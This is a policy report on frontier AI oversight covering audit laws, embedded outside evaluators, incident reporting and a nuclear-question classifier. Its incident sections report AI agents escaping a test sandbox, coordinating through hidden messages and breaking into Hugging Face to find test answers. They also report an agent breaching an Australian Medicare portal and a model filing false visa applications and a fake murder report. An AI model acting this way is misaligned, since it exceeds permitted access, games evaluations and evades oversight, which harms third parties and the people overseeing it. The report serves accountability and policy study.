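The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real authority. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. State officials also receive the redacted copy, so the attorney general may have to judge a developer's conduct from a report that the developer has redacted.

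Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work. The law firm Akerman notes that the law does not let Illinois decide which models are good or bad. As under SB 53, companies set their own limits.

A clean audit does not protect a company from lawsuits over harm. The Illinois bill, in the version the state Senate passed, kept all duties and remedies under other laws. It set maximum fines of $1 million for a first violation, including a missed audit, and $3 million for later ones, and only the attorney general could seek them.

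The Illinois law lets a developer follow a federal standard instead if the state finds that the standard requires equivalent incident reporting and audits. Two members of Congress, one from each party, have published a draft called the "Great American AI Act". According to DLA Piper (2026), it would have the federal government license and oversee the organisations that audit large developers. If Congress passed it, Illinois might accept it as equivalent.

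Anthropic backed SB 315, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in June that such transparency laws were no longer enough. He wants mandatory outside testing for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to The Decoder's article *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Under his proposal, a government agency, unlike Illinois auditors, could block or withdraw a dangerous model, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft.

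### California's rules for auditors

California approached the problem from the other side. Two laws of 9 September 2026 regulate auditors, but neither makes a developer hire one.

AB 1405 creates a public register of auditors by 1 January 2029 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From then on, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of the internal controls that a company needs to comply with California law. This would cover a check on whether a developer follows its SB 53 framework, but probably not a separate test of a model's hacking ability.

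Registered auditors may not:

- audit a company if they have a business or financial tie that could reasonably be expected to impair their independence
- evaluate systems or controls that they helped design or run
- seek or accept a job with the company while working on its audit
- assign staff who had a major role in the audited work at the company during the previous 12 months

An earlier version also banned auditors from taking a job with the company for a year after the audit. Legislators dropped that ban, so an auditor can join the company immediately after finishing a report. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's independence rules instead of the ones in the list.

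The auditor's report must describe any material gaps in the evidence and anything within its scope that the auditor did not assess. The auditor gives the report to the company, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it. The state can remove an auditor from the register for breaking the rules, but must first give the auditor a reasonable chance to fix the problem or contest the removal.

The other law, SB 813, gives special status to auditors with proven expertise in judging AI risks. By 1 January 2028 a state agency must set criteria for these "independent verification organisations" and procedures for suspending them. The agency must consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets the organisations accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess, as long as the fees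 do not depend on the findings.

Neither law gives companies immunity. Under SB 813, a company's approved type of audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action" when someone sues over harm from an AI system. A court can count the audit as a sign of care and still hold the company liable. AB 1405 contains no protection for audited companies.

### Private regulators licensed by government

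SB 813 began as a more ambitious bill based on the idea of regulatory markets. In such a market, the government sets the safety outcomes it wants and licenses several private bodies to achieve them. Each developer chooses and pays one of these bodies, which writes detailed rules, tests the developer's models and certifies those that pass. The government checks the bodies' work and withdraws the licences of those that do it badly.

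A private body could pay engineers more than CAISI can and could change its tests without waiting for legislators. Several competing bodies might also find cheaper or more accurate ways to test. But developers may prefer the body with the weakest requirements. The government would have to recognise that a body was lenient before revoking its licence, and this takes much of the technical knowledge that the government was relying on private bodies to provide.

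CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes how California might have used outside auditors. An early version of the bill would have let the attorney general license private bodies for renewable three-year terms. Each body would have had to present a plan for reducing major risks, including hacking, weapons and models acting on their own. It could then have certified models and later withdrawn the certificate.

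If a certified model injured someone, a court would have presumed that its developer took reasonable care unless the other side showed otherwise. The presumption would have given developers a reason to volunteer for certification, but it would also have made it harder for an injured person to win in court, even if the certificate had been issued carelessly. The final law dropped both the certificates and the presumption, which helps people who sue but gives developers less reason to pay for a voluntary audit.

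The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, as the bill's source. Virginia has passed a law to study whether independent verification organisations would work there, according to DLA Piper.

### Auditors who depend on the companies they audit

Financial auditing shows why critics worry about who pays the auditor. Enron, an American energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts and overstating its profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other services in 2000, so Andersen had a great deal to lose by challenging its client.

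Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The act stopped auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the public companies they audit and made a committee of the company's board responsible for hiring them. Companies still pay for their audits, but the act also created a public oversight board that inspects audit firms and has the legal authority to punish them.

The California and Illinois AI laws include only part of this. California bars auditors from reviewing their own work and can investigate complaints, but neither state requires regular inspections of auditors. Illinois bars auditors from having a financial interest in a client, which clearly covers owning shares but may not cover a separate consulting contract. In both states the company chooses its auditor and can replace one it finds too strict.

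A state could instead assign auditors and pay them from a levy on developers, but few organisations can do the audits. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC in *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that the field still needs a viable business model.

Refusing payment reduces an evaluator's conflict of interest without removing it. METR does not accept compensation for its evaluations, but its *Featured Research* acknowledges that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given METR access to models and free use of them. A company that disliked METR's conclusions could stop providing either.

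### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Amodei pledged to bring outside evaluators into Anthropic, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, though no law required either company to do so. The evaluators were to have access comparable to an employee's. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, they would be able to observe training, speak with staff and examine how Anthropic builds and deploys its models.

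Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Anthropic pays for the work directly, and the two companies already had a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the developers they assess. The objection deserves to be taken seriously, given that Arthur Andersen audited Enron while also selling it consulting services.

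METR's arrangement is more independent. By 15 October, six of its employees had Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk-assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The six cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public without revealing the redacted material.

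Anthropic is creating three levels of access for outside evaluators, and METR has the highest. At the lowest level, evaluators investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started at this level by reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

Anthropic compared giving six METR researchers employee-level access to the way government examiners work permanently inside the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and that big banks get whole teams of examiners. He is probably right about the workload, but a more basic difference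 is that bank examiners have legal authority, and a bank cannot end their access when it dislikes a report.

OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the task, the four organizations can see unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the staff responsible. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months to examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company and whether its safeguards would detect this.

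Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something, but the confirmation requirement still gives OpenAI some control over information that outsiders would not find in documents.

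In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised the choice of evaluators but argued that the agreements don't give them the employee-level access Altman had promised. That seems right, since OpenAI grants access task by task and calls these assessments a first phase. OpenAI presented them as meeting its commitments under the Accord, a claim Mowshowitz finds plausible.

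Evaluators also need employees who feel free to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three people, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, told CNBC they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If that is true, evaluators will learn less from interviews at OpenAI, regardless of what the contracts allow.

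### METR's review of an Anthropic risk report

METR had already reviewed Anthropic's work before it began working inside the company. In May 2026, it published an assessment of the section of Anthropic's February risk report on the danger that AI could speed up AI research. This was an adequacy review, in which METR asked whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusion.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists some of the unpublished evidence METR had: a draft of an internal review, five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public report, and answers to more than two dozen questions. The reviewers tried to mark each place where this evidence influenced their conclusions.

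METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, the wording and detail of its questions, and earlier research showing that people answer such surveys inaccurately. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely.

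An outside reviewer therefore said publicly that a developer's safety argument was not good enough, although the reviewer depended on that developer for access. Anthropic still let the reviewer return. METR's *Updates* includes reviews, published on 20 October and 5 November, of two sections of the August risk report. It also describes a three-week test of OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents, in which one METR employee and one Redwood Research employee found several new weaknesses.

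The May review covered only one section of one report, however, and METR relied largely on what Anthropic supplied. A company that makes a poor argument has not shown that its model is safe, but the model is not necessarily dangerous. METR could not require Anthropic to change anything, and the review does not show that Anthropic delayed or altered a model.

### A self-regulatory organisation

A single industry body could set common standards for all these auditors. Daws (October 2026) reported in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Jay Clayton, chair of the Super Intelligence Force, might let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security. Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, discussed self-regulation among the Force's priorities.

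The closest American model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees firms that buy and sell securities for the public. FINRA writes rules for its members, inspects them and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which Clayton used to chair, approves most of its rules and can overturn its disciplinary decisions. A broker that deals with the public generally has to join FINRA, whereas developers under regulatory markets could choose between competing private bodies.

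An AI version could draw on the developers' knowledge and money, and a common standard would make it harder for them to shop for a lenient auditor. But the largest developers would probably dominate it, which creates a risk of regulatory capture, and it would face the same antitrust risk as the Accord.

FINRA works because federal law requires brokers to join and gives the SEC power over it. Unless Congress gave a federal body similar power over AI developers, a developer could leave a similar organisation for AI as soon as a rule became expensive to follow.

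## Incident reporting and joint response

Because a model can do something dangerous between scheduled audits and tests, governments also want developers to tell them when something goes wrong. In 2026, AI agents from several developers got into computer systems they had no permission to use. The public learned of these cases from victims, journalists, a prime minister and the companies themselves, not from an official reporting system. California officials decided that their state's reporting system did not cover the best-known case. The federal government has demanded reports but has not said what will happen to a company that fails to send them.

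### From the first alert to publication

Suppose a developer is testing an AI agent and the agent gets into a hospital's booking system. A monitoring tool has to raise an alert, and someone has to recognise that the cause is a model acting outside its limits rather than an ordinary software fault. The developer then tells the authorities and the hospital, which may not have noticed anything. The developer and the hospital investigate together, because the developer's records show what the agent did and the hospital's show what it accessed. Each fixes its own weaknesses, and one of them publishes an account so that other hospitals and developers can check for the same problem.

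If the developer misreads the alert, the later steps don't happen. Legal deadlines don't solve this, because they usually start when a company discovers an incident.

On 16 October 2026, CAISI, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices covering most of these steps. Members of CAISI's industry consortium commented on them. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies define a "control incident" as one in which agents take significant, uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits or oversight, whether or not anyone is hurt.

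Under the practices, developers should define what each agent may do, shut agents down if monitoring fails, and keep the evidence investigators will need. Before restarting the agents, staff should check that the monitoring and shutdown controls work.

### Where the reports go

| Channel | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's Office of Emergency Services (law) | Catastrophic harm; death or injury from a loss of control or stolen model weights; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | State officials, who may share it with lawmakers, the governor and other agencies |
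| EU AI Office (law) | Serious incidents involving models with systemic risk | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice, depending on the harm | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| CISA, CAISI and the NSA (voluntary) | Control incidents and near misses | None | CAISI and the NSA; the public "where appropriate" |
| Frontier Model Forum (voluntary) | Vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities | None published | Other member companies |
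| Super Intelligence Force (a demand with no stated penalty) | Security incidents involving a company's models | Immediately | Federal authorities and the organisations affected |

Under California's law, an incident report must give the date and nature of the incident and state whether it involved the use of a frontier model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The reports are largely secret. The public cannot obtain them through records requests, and officials may redact the copies they give lawmakers, according to CalMatters (2025). Starting in 2027, the state's emergency office will publish a yearly summary without names, according to McGuireWoods (2025). Another developer with the same weakness might not learn of an incident until that summary comes out.

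CISA already exchanged information on cyber threats with companies through its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, and in January 2025 it published a guide to sharing information about AI incidents there. The October practices add CAISI and the NSA as recipients and extend reporting to near misses, which companies can learn from before anyone outside is harmed.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier AI safety, announced an information-sharing agreement among its members in March 2025. Its members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not xAI. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) found very few public details about how the agreement works. Outsiders cannot tell whether the members used it to warn each other in 2026.

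Around 10 October, the Super Intelligence Force, the White House group that coordinates AI policy, told companies that notifying those affected and repairing the damage was "not optional" and a national-security duty. The Force has no legal power to compel reports, so TRT Haber's *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu* goes too far in presenting the demand as the start of mandatory accountability. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* points out that no one has explained how officials would monitor compliance. Six days after the demand, three federal agencies published practices that describe much the same reporting as voluntary.

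The Super Intelligence Force may eventually have a working system to give the government early warning of breaches and jailbreaks. Emil Michael, one of the Force's vice chairs, will build it, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. Agents got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for answers to the test. The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the longer technical report published with it.

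| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; staff trace it to a hacking test but advise that the test can continue |
| 5 July | After another alert, staff take the affected system offline; hacking tests resume on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
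| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has contained an attack by an unidentified AI agent |
| 19 July | OpenAI starts investigating a new alert |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its role |
| Late July | Hugging Face publishes a technical review |
| 5 August | OpenAI gives further details at Black Hat, a security conference |
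| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report; METR and Redwood Research publish a separate one |

OpenAI told Hugging Face, the victim, on the day it understood what had happened, and told the public the next day. Reaching that understanding took longer. Staff had seen signs of trouble in May and June, but the leaders who handled the 5 July alert did not understand that agents were working together. OpenAI accepts that some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner. Hugging Face had to find and stop the intrusion itself, and had reported it to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

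OpenAI dealt much faster with an ordinary software flaw. On 6 July, a day after the second alert, it told a supplier about a weakness that agents had used. Security teams have long had a routine for reporting software flaws, but OpenAI did not have an equally reliable one for misbehaving models. It has since promised to centralise its incident response.

The published reviews cover the agents' behaviour better than OpenAI's. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face's review supported OpenAI's claim that the agents were looking for test answers and had not set out to cause damage. This is fairly strong support because Hugging Face, as the victim, had no obvious reason to excuse OpenAI. The security firm CrowdStrike helped check the findings of OpenAI's own 37-page report.

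METR and Redwood Research wrote a 91-page report at OpenAI's request. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered the place where agents left messages and that about 700 had joined the attack. According to Mission Local, the researchers agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and repaired the failure.

OpenAI also limited the period the outside reviewers could study. Mission Local gives it as 26 June to 13 July, while Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives 7 to 13 July. Both periods leave out the signs staff noticed in May. The reviewers therefore could not explain why OpenAI had not stopped the tests earlier, which was the question that mattered most to regulators.

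On 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's emergency office told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under the state's reporting law. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* attributes this partly to an exclusion for safety evaluations. But that exclusion covers only tests designed to provoke deception, so the law's harm and risk requirements are the more likely reason.

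Scott Wiener believes his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. That is plausible, because a model acting on its own could have counted as a reportable incident under the bill. But the incident also had to increase the risk of critical harm, and OpenAI could have disputed that it did.

### The Australian Medicare portal

After the July attack, OpenAI searched for similar cases and found an earlier one, in which an agent researching medical spending had got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. On 23 November, the government released almost 100 pages of official emails and messages that show what happened after OpenAI reported the incident. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives most of the dates.

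| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent gets into the portal and retrieves public and non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident internally |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff find the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness, inform the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's digital intelligence agency) and take the portal offline |
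| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it |
| 6 October | OpenAI apologises at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney |

OpenAI told Australia about the breach 83 days after it happened and at least 29 days after OpenAI staff recorded it. The company said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told the hearing that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

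OpenAI sent its message to an address meant for security tips from the public, where it sat for almost 36 hours. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports Kwon's explanation that staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical counterparts. Staff apparently had no procedure for telling a government that their agent had broken into its website, although they had one for reporting a website's weakness.

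The Australian government was slow too. Services Australia rated the incident as low impact, and the national AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after the email. By 18 September, the minister's staff worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government did. The agency's head of information security planned to ask the company to publish nothing without mutual agreement. Victims, particularly governments, can therefore have their own reasons to delay publication.

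OpenAI now promises to notify affected organisations even when it does not fully understand what happened. Shortly before the hearing, it told the government of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. This is good evidence that its conduct changed, although the change followed a public scandal and no law required it.

The company is also reviewing tests of its agents going back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). By the time of the hearing, it had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents, and it said the search was costing more than $500,000 a day. A smaller developer might not be able to afford a comparable search, and the reporting rules would not help with incidents it never found.

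### How other incidents became public

Anthropic and Meta themselves disclosed that their models had got into outside systems during tests. UK AISI did the same after its own incident in July.

Mission Local reports that another OpenAI case, in which agents took over a German website in May, became public through Reuters. Publishing some incidents is therefore poor evidence that a company has published them all.

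Incidents involving Anthropic's models prompted the Force's demand. One test model had submitted visa applications through a State Department web form, one in May and 19 in August. A model had also sent Philadelphia police a false report of a murder. Anthropic told the department and the police, but it didn't tell the police until more than two months after the false report, according to TRT Haber. The public learned of the incidents from a company report, which did not name the systems involved, and from Axios, which obtained more details from officials. The Force's chair, Jay Clayton, demanded full transparency towards everyone affected and the public, according to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*.

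None of these cases appears to have become public through a legally required report. The EU's reporting channel may still have worked as designed, because the reports OpenAI and Anthropic sent the Commission go to officials, not the public.

Voluntary disclosure has clearly helped in one way, by giving another developer a reason to check for similar incidents. After OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of records for similar breaches of Australian government websites and told the Australian hearing that it had found none.

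### Official inquiries

US state officials reacted quickly to the Hugging Face attack. By 4 August, 15 attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve its records, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Alabama announced a subpoena on 24 August, and the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) alleged a "complete lack of oversight". California sent a subpoena in September and sued in November.

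A Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was conducting a broader investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack.

Australia set up a task force and ordered a rapid review of the Medicare breach. It is also considering whether OpenAI broke Australian law and whether to make companies report AI-related cyber incidents. The government plans dedicated AI safety legislation for 2027. In the EU, officials have questioned OpenAI and Anthropic and were considering formal proceedings in early December.

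These investigators have legal powers that METR and Redwood lacked, but they don't always get quick answers. California's attorney general said in November that OpenAI had still not answered detailed questions about its incidents, according to the Los Angeles Times. Officials also can't start investigating until they hear of an incident, which in these cases usually depended on the company or the victim disclosing it.

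### Competition law and fear of liability

US competition law forbids rivals from fixing prices, dividing up markets or agreeing to limit what they sell. Sharing sensitive business information can also be illegal if it helps them do any of these things. If one developer warns another that one of its own unreleased models escaped from a test, the warning may also reveal what the developer is building and that the launch will be late. If both companies then slow down, a customer could accuse them of agreeing to it.

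Felstead argues that the possibility of an antitrust case can discourage companies from sharing information even where the law would allow it. In 2024, Anthropic asked regulators to explain what cooperation on safety is permissible. That same year, the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, leaving companies with less guidance about what the law allows.

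The risk of breaching competition law seems smaller for incident reports than for a joint agreement to pause development. A company can describe what an agent did and how staff stopped it without mentioning prices, customers or launch dates. Competition law also doesn't explain why OpenAI took so long to tell Australia, since a government health agency is not its competitor.

Felstead proposes new guidance from regulators and legislation modelled on existing rules for sharing information and doing joint research. Congress set a precedent in cybersecurity in 2015, when it protected companies that exchanged information on cyber threats from antitrust claims and from some lawsuits over the sharing. A similar law for AI incidents could exclude commercial plans, so that companies could not use safety as cover for dividing up a market. A go-between such as CAISI could also remove details of those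 plans from a warning before passing it on.

Liability is probably a stronger reason for developers to stay silent. California's lawsuit cites OpenAI's own safety disclosures, and other developers have presumably noticed. A cautious lawyer might tell a company to say nothing until it is sure of the facts. Kwon said OpenAI delayed in Australia because it was unsure of the facts, but he did not mention liability.

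US aviation has a partial remedy for this problem. Pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes to NASA's confidential reporting system can usually avoid a penalty, but this protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. An AI version could protect reports of near misses while leaving developers fully liable when an agent breaks into someone else's system. Extending the protection to break-ins would probably bring in more reports, but it could deprive victims of evidence they need in court.

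Some developers now support mandatory reporting. OpenAI told the Australian hearing that a mandatory system would set "clear expectations". Such a system would also apply to competitors that have so far disclosed nothing. If a law required a short first notice within days and a full report later, a company could no longer cite an unfinished investigation as a reason not to report.

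## Safeguards built jointly by agencies and developers

In a few cases officials have helped developers build a safeguard, rather than only testing one or asking for reports when it failed. The clearest example is a filter for questions about nuclear weapons that Anthropic developed with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. In a test it caught almost 95% of the dangerous questions. Britain has passed a law to let approved organisations check whether AI models will produce child sexual abuse imagery, but nobody appears to have used it yet. NIST, the US standards agency, has drafted technical guidance and runs a large industry consortium, but there is only slight evidence so far that others use the guidance.

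### A filter for nuclear questions

Nuclear reactors and nuclear weapons share some of the same physics. A filter that blocked every question about uranium would block engineering students' coursework questions, but a looser one might let through answers that help someone build a weapon. To design a good filter, a company has to know which details matter to a weapons programme, and the government keeps much of that secret. The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) had that knowledge, but it did not run the model and could not simply read the conversations of Anthropic's users, because the company had to protect their data.

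The work began with tests in April 2024, when NNSA staff started trying to get dangerous information out of Claude 3 Sonnet, and later Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment.

After a year of this work, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* explains that officials wrote the list at a classification level that let the company's staff see it. NNSA has not published it. An invented example of an indicator is a note that two topics are worrying when they come up together, without an explanation of why the combination helps a bomb-maker.

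Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, a program that labels conversations much as a spam filter labels email. To test it without real users' messages, the company took example prompts from NNSA and generated more like them, over 300 in all, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. NNSA checked the classifier's labels, Anthropic revised the classifier, and they repeated the process.

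### What the test results mean at scale

The classifier caught 94.8% of the prompts about nuclear weapons and did not flag any harmless prompts. It labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly.

Those three figures also indicate roughly how many of the test prompts were harmless. If every error was a missed weapons question, about 73% of the prompts were about weapons, which leaves only about 80 harmless prompts in a set of 300. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations would still have about a 45% chance of making no mistakes on 80 of them. The perfect score on harmless prompts therefore does not show that false alarms are rare enough for a service with millions of users.

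Suppose users hold a million conversations about nuclear topics, and 100 of them are real attempts to get help with a weapon. The classifier would catch about 95 and miss about five. How useful those 95 catches are depends on the false-alarm rate:

| False-alarm rate | Harmless conversations flagged | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100% |
| 0.1% | About 1,000 | About 9% |
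| 1% | About 10,000 | About 1% |

At a rate of 1%, reviewers would have to read about 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. If the company blocked every flagged conversation automatically, it would turn away 10,000 people with legitimate questions.

The detection rate is uncertain too. Anthropic did not say whether it set aside some prompts for a final test, and a classifier usually scores better on examples used to improve it. Anthropic also acknowledges that the prompts were clearly harmful or clearly harmless, whereas a spy would presumably disguise harmful questions as a student's.

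### The filter in use

Anthropic announced the classifier in August 2025, when it was already running on a share of Claude's traffic as an experiment. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier wrongly flagged people who were only discussing them. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, had enough context to identify these as harmless. Reviewing flags in two stages is a sensible way to address the problem in the table.

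Anthropic also reports that the classifier flagged deliberately worrying prompts that some of the company's own testers sent to Claude. This is better evidence than the original test because these testers did not know about the classifier. But Anthropic has not said how many such prompts the classifier missed, and it did not describe any real attempt at misuse that the classifier caught. No detection or false-alarm rates for real traffic appear to be public.

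Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could build similar classifiers with NNSA. No other developer appears to have announced one. Some may have built them without saying so, since a company has some reason not to publicize what its classifiers detect. It is also unclear whether NNSA and Anthropic kept updating their classifier after the administration's disputes with the company in 2026.

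Even so, the project changed what Anthropic does. The company could have written a nuclear filter on its own, but would have had to guess at some of what makes a question dangerous. The filter does not cover other developers' models, though, including those that people download and run themselves.

### The British law on testing for child abuse imagery

British developers and charities faced a legal obstacle to testing whether image models would refuse requests for child sexual abuse material, because if a model complied, the tester might have committed a crime. The Protection of Children Act 1978 has covered realistic computer-made images since Parliament amended it in 1994, and a separate 1988 law criminalises possession. Mondaq's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* quotes the lawyer Vicky Lankester, who says it is "irrelevant" whether an image shows a real child if it looks like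 a photograph.

In November 2025 the government proposed an exception. The amendments described in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025) extended it to tests for extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. Parliament passed it as part of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), which received royal assent on 29 April.

The Act lets a minister create a defence for people the government authorises to test technology. These testers may check whether someone built or adapted a tool to make illegal images, or whether an ordinary tool can make them. The minister can attach conditions to an authorisation, suspend or withdraw it, and charge fees to cover costs. The UK government also wanted to be able to fine testers who break safety conditions, because the material is sensitive.

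The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reports that ministers say they want to authorise technology companies and child-safety charities to do the testing. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), which finds abuse imagery online and works to have it removed, is a likely candidate. PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025) reports that experts in AI and child safety are to oversee the testing, prevent leaks and support the researchers, who may find the work distressing.

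The Act's testing provisions protect an authorised tester from prosecution. They put no new obligations on developers, although MLex's *AI developers to face new UK testing rules* (2025) described the measure as doing so. A developer does not have to submit a model or let a charity see it before release. *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse material reached record high in 2025* (Henrys, 2026) reports a poll by the research firm Savanta in which 78% of British adults wanted companies to have to test for harms before release.

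The minister's power to create the defence took effect on 29 June 2026, but the defence depends on further regulations, which ministers do not appear to have made by early December. There are therefore no test results, and a developer that wants to check its safeguards this way still faces the same legal problem as before.

The same Act makes it a crime to possess or supply an AI model adapted to make abuse imagery, with a maximum sentence of five years. That offence was not in force in late August. The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) says the testing defence is meant to let suitable organisations hold such models for research. If the offence takes effect before the defence, a charity that studies these models could be breaking the law.

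The need for safeguards is growing. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) assessed 6,310 illegal AI-made images in the first half of 2026, compared with just over 4,500 in all of 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Strikes Back Against AI Child Abuse With Tough New Rules*. These figures can't show whether jointly built safeguards work, because nobody has relied on them yet, and such counts also rise when detection improves. Later figures may not show it either, because offenders often retrain an existing model on abuse images, and testing the developer's original version would only partly address that. A better measure would be how often a model's safeguards fail before and after its developer repairs them, if testers publish those results.

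### NIST's guidance and its consortium

NIST's consortium has more than 280 member organisations, including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium in May 2026 and gave it a wider purpose that includes promoting the use of American AI. One of its six groups will write "zero drafts", thorough early versions of standards that NIST then passes to the private bodies that issue them. Another, on chemical and biological security, restarts an earlier group.

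It is hard to find out what the consortium's members have contributed. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* limits what they can say publicly to a short approved statement about their membership, though they can submit an article for clearance. In July the agency expected work to resume "in earnest" in August, which suggests that little had been happening. Members did comment on the incident practices that three agencies published in October.

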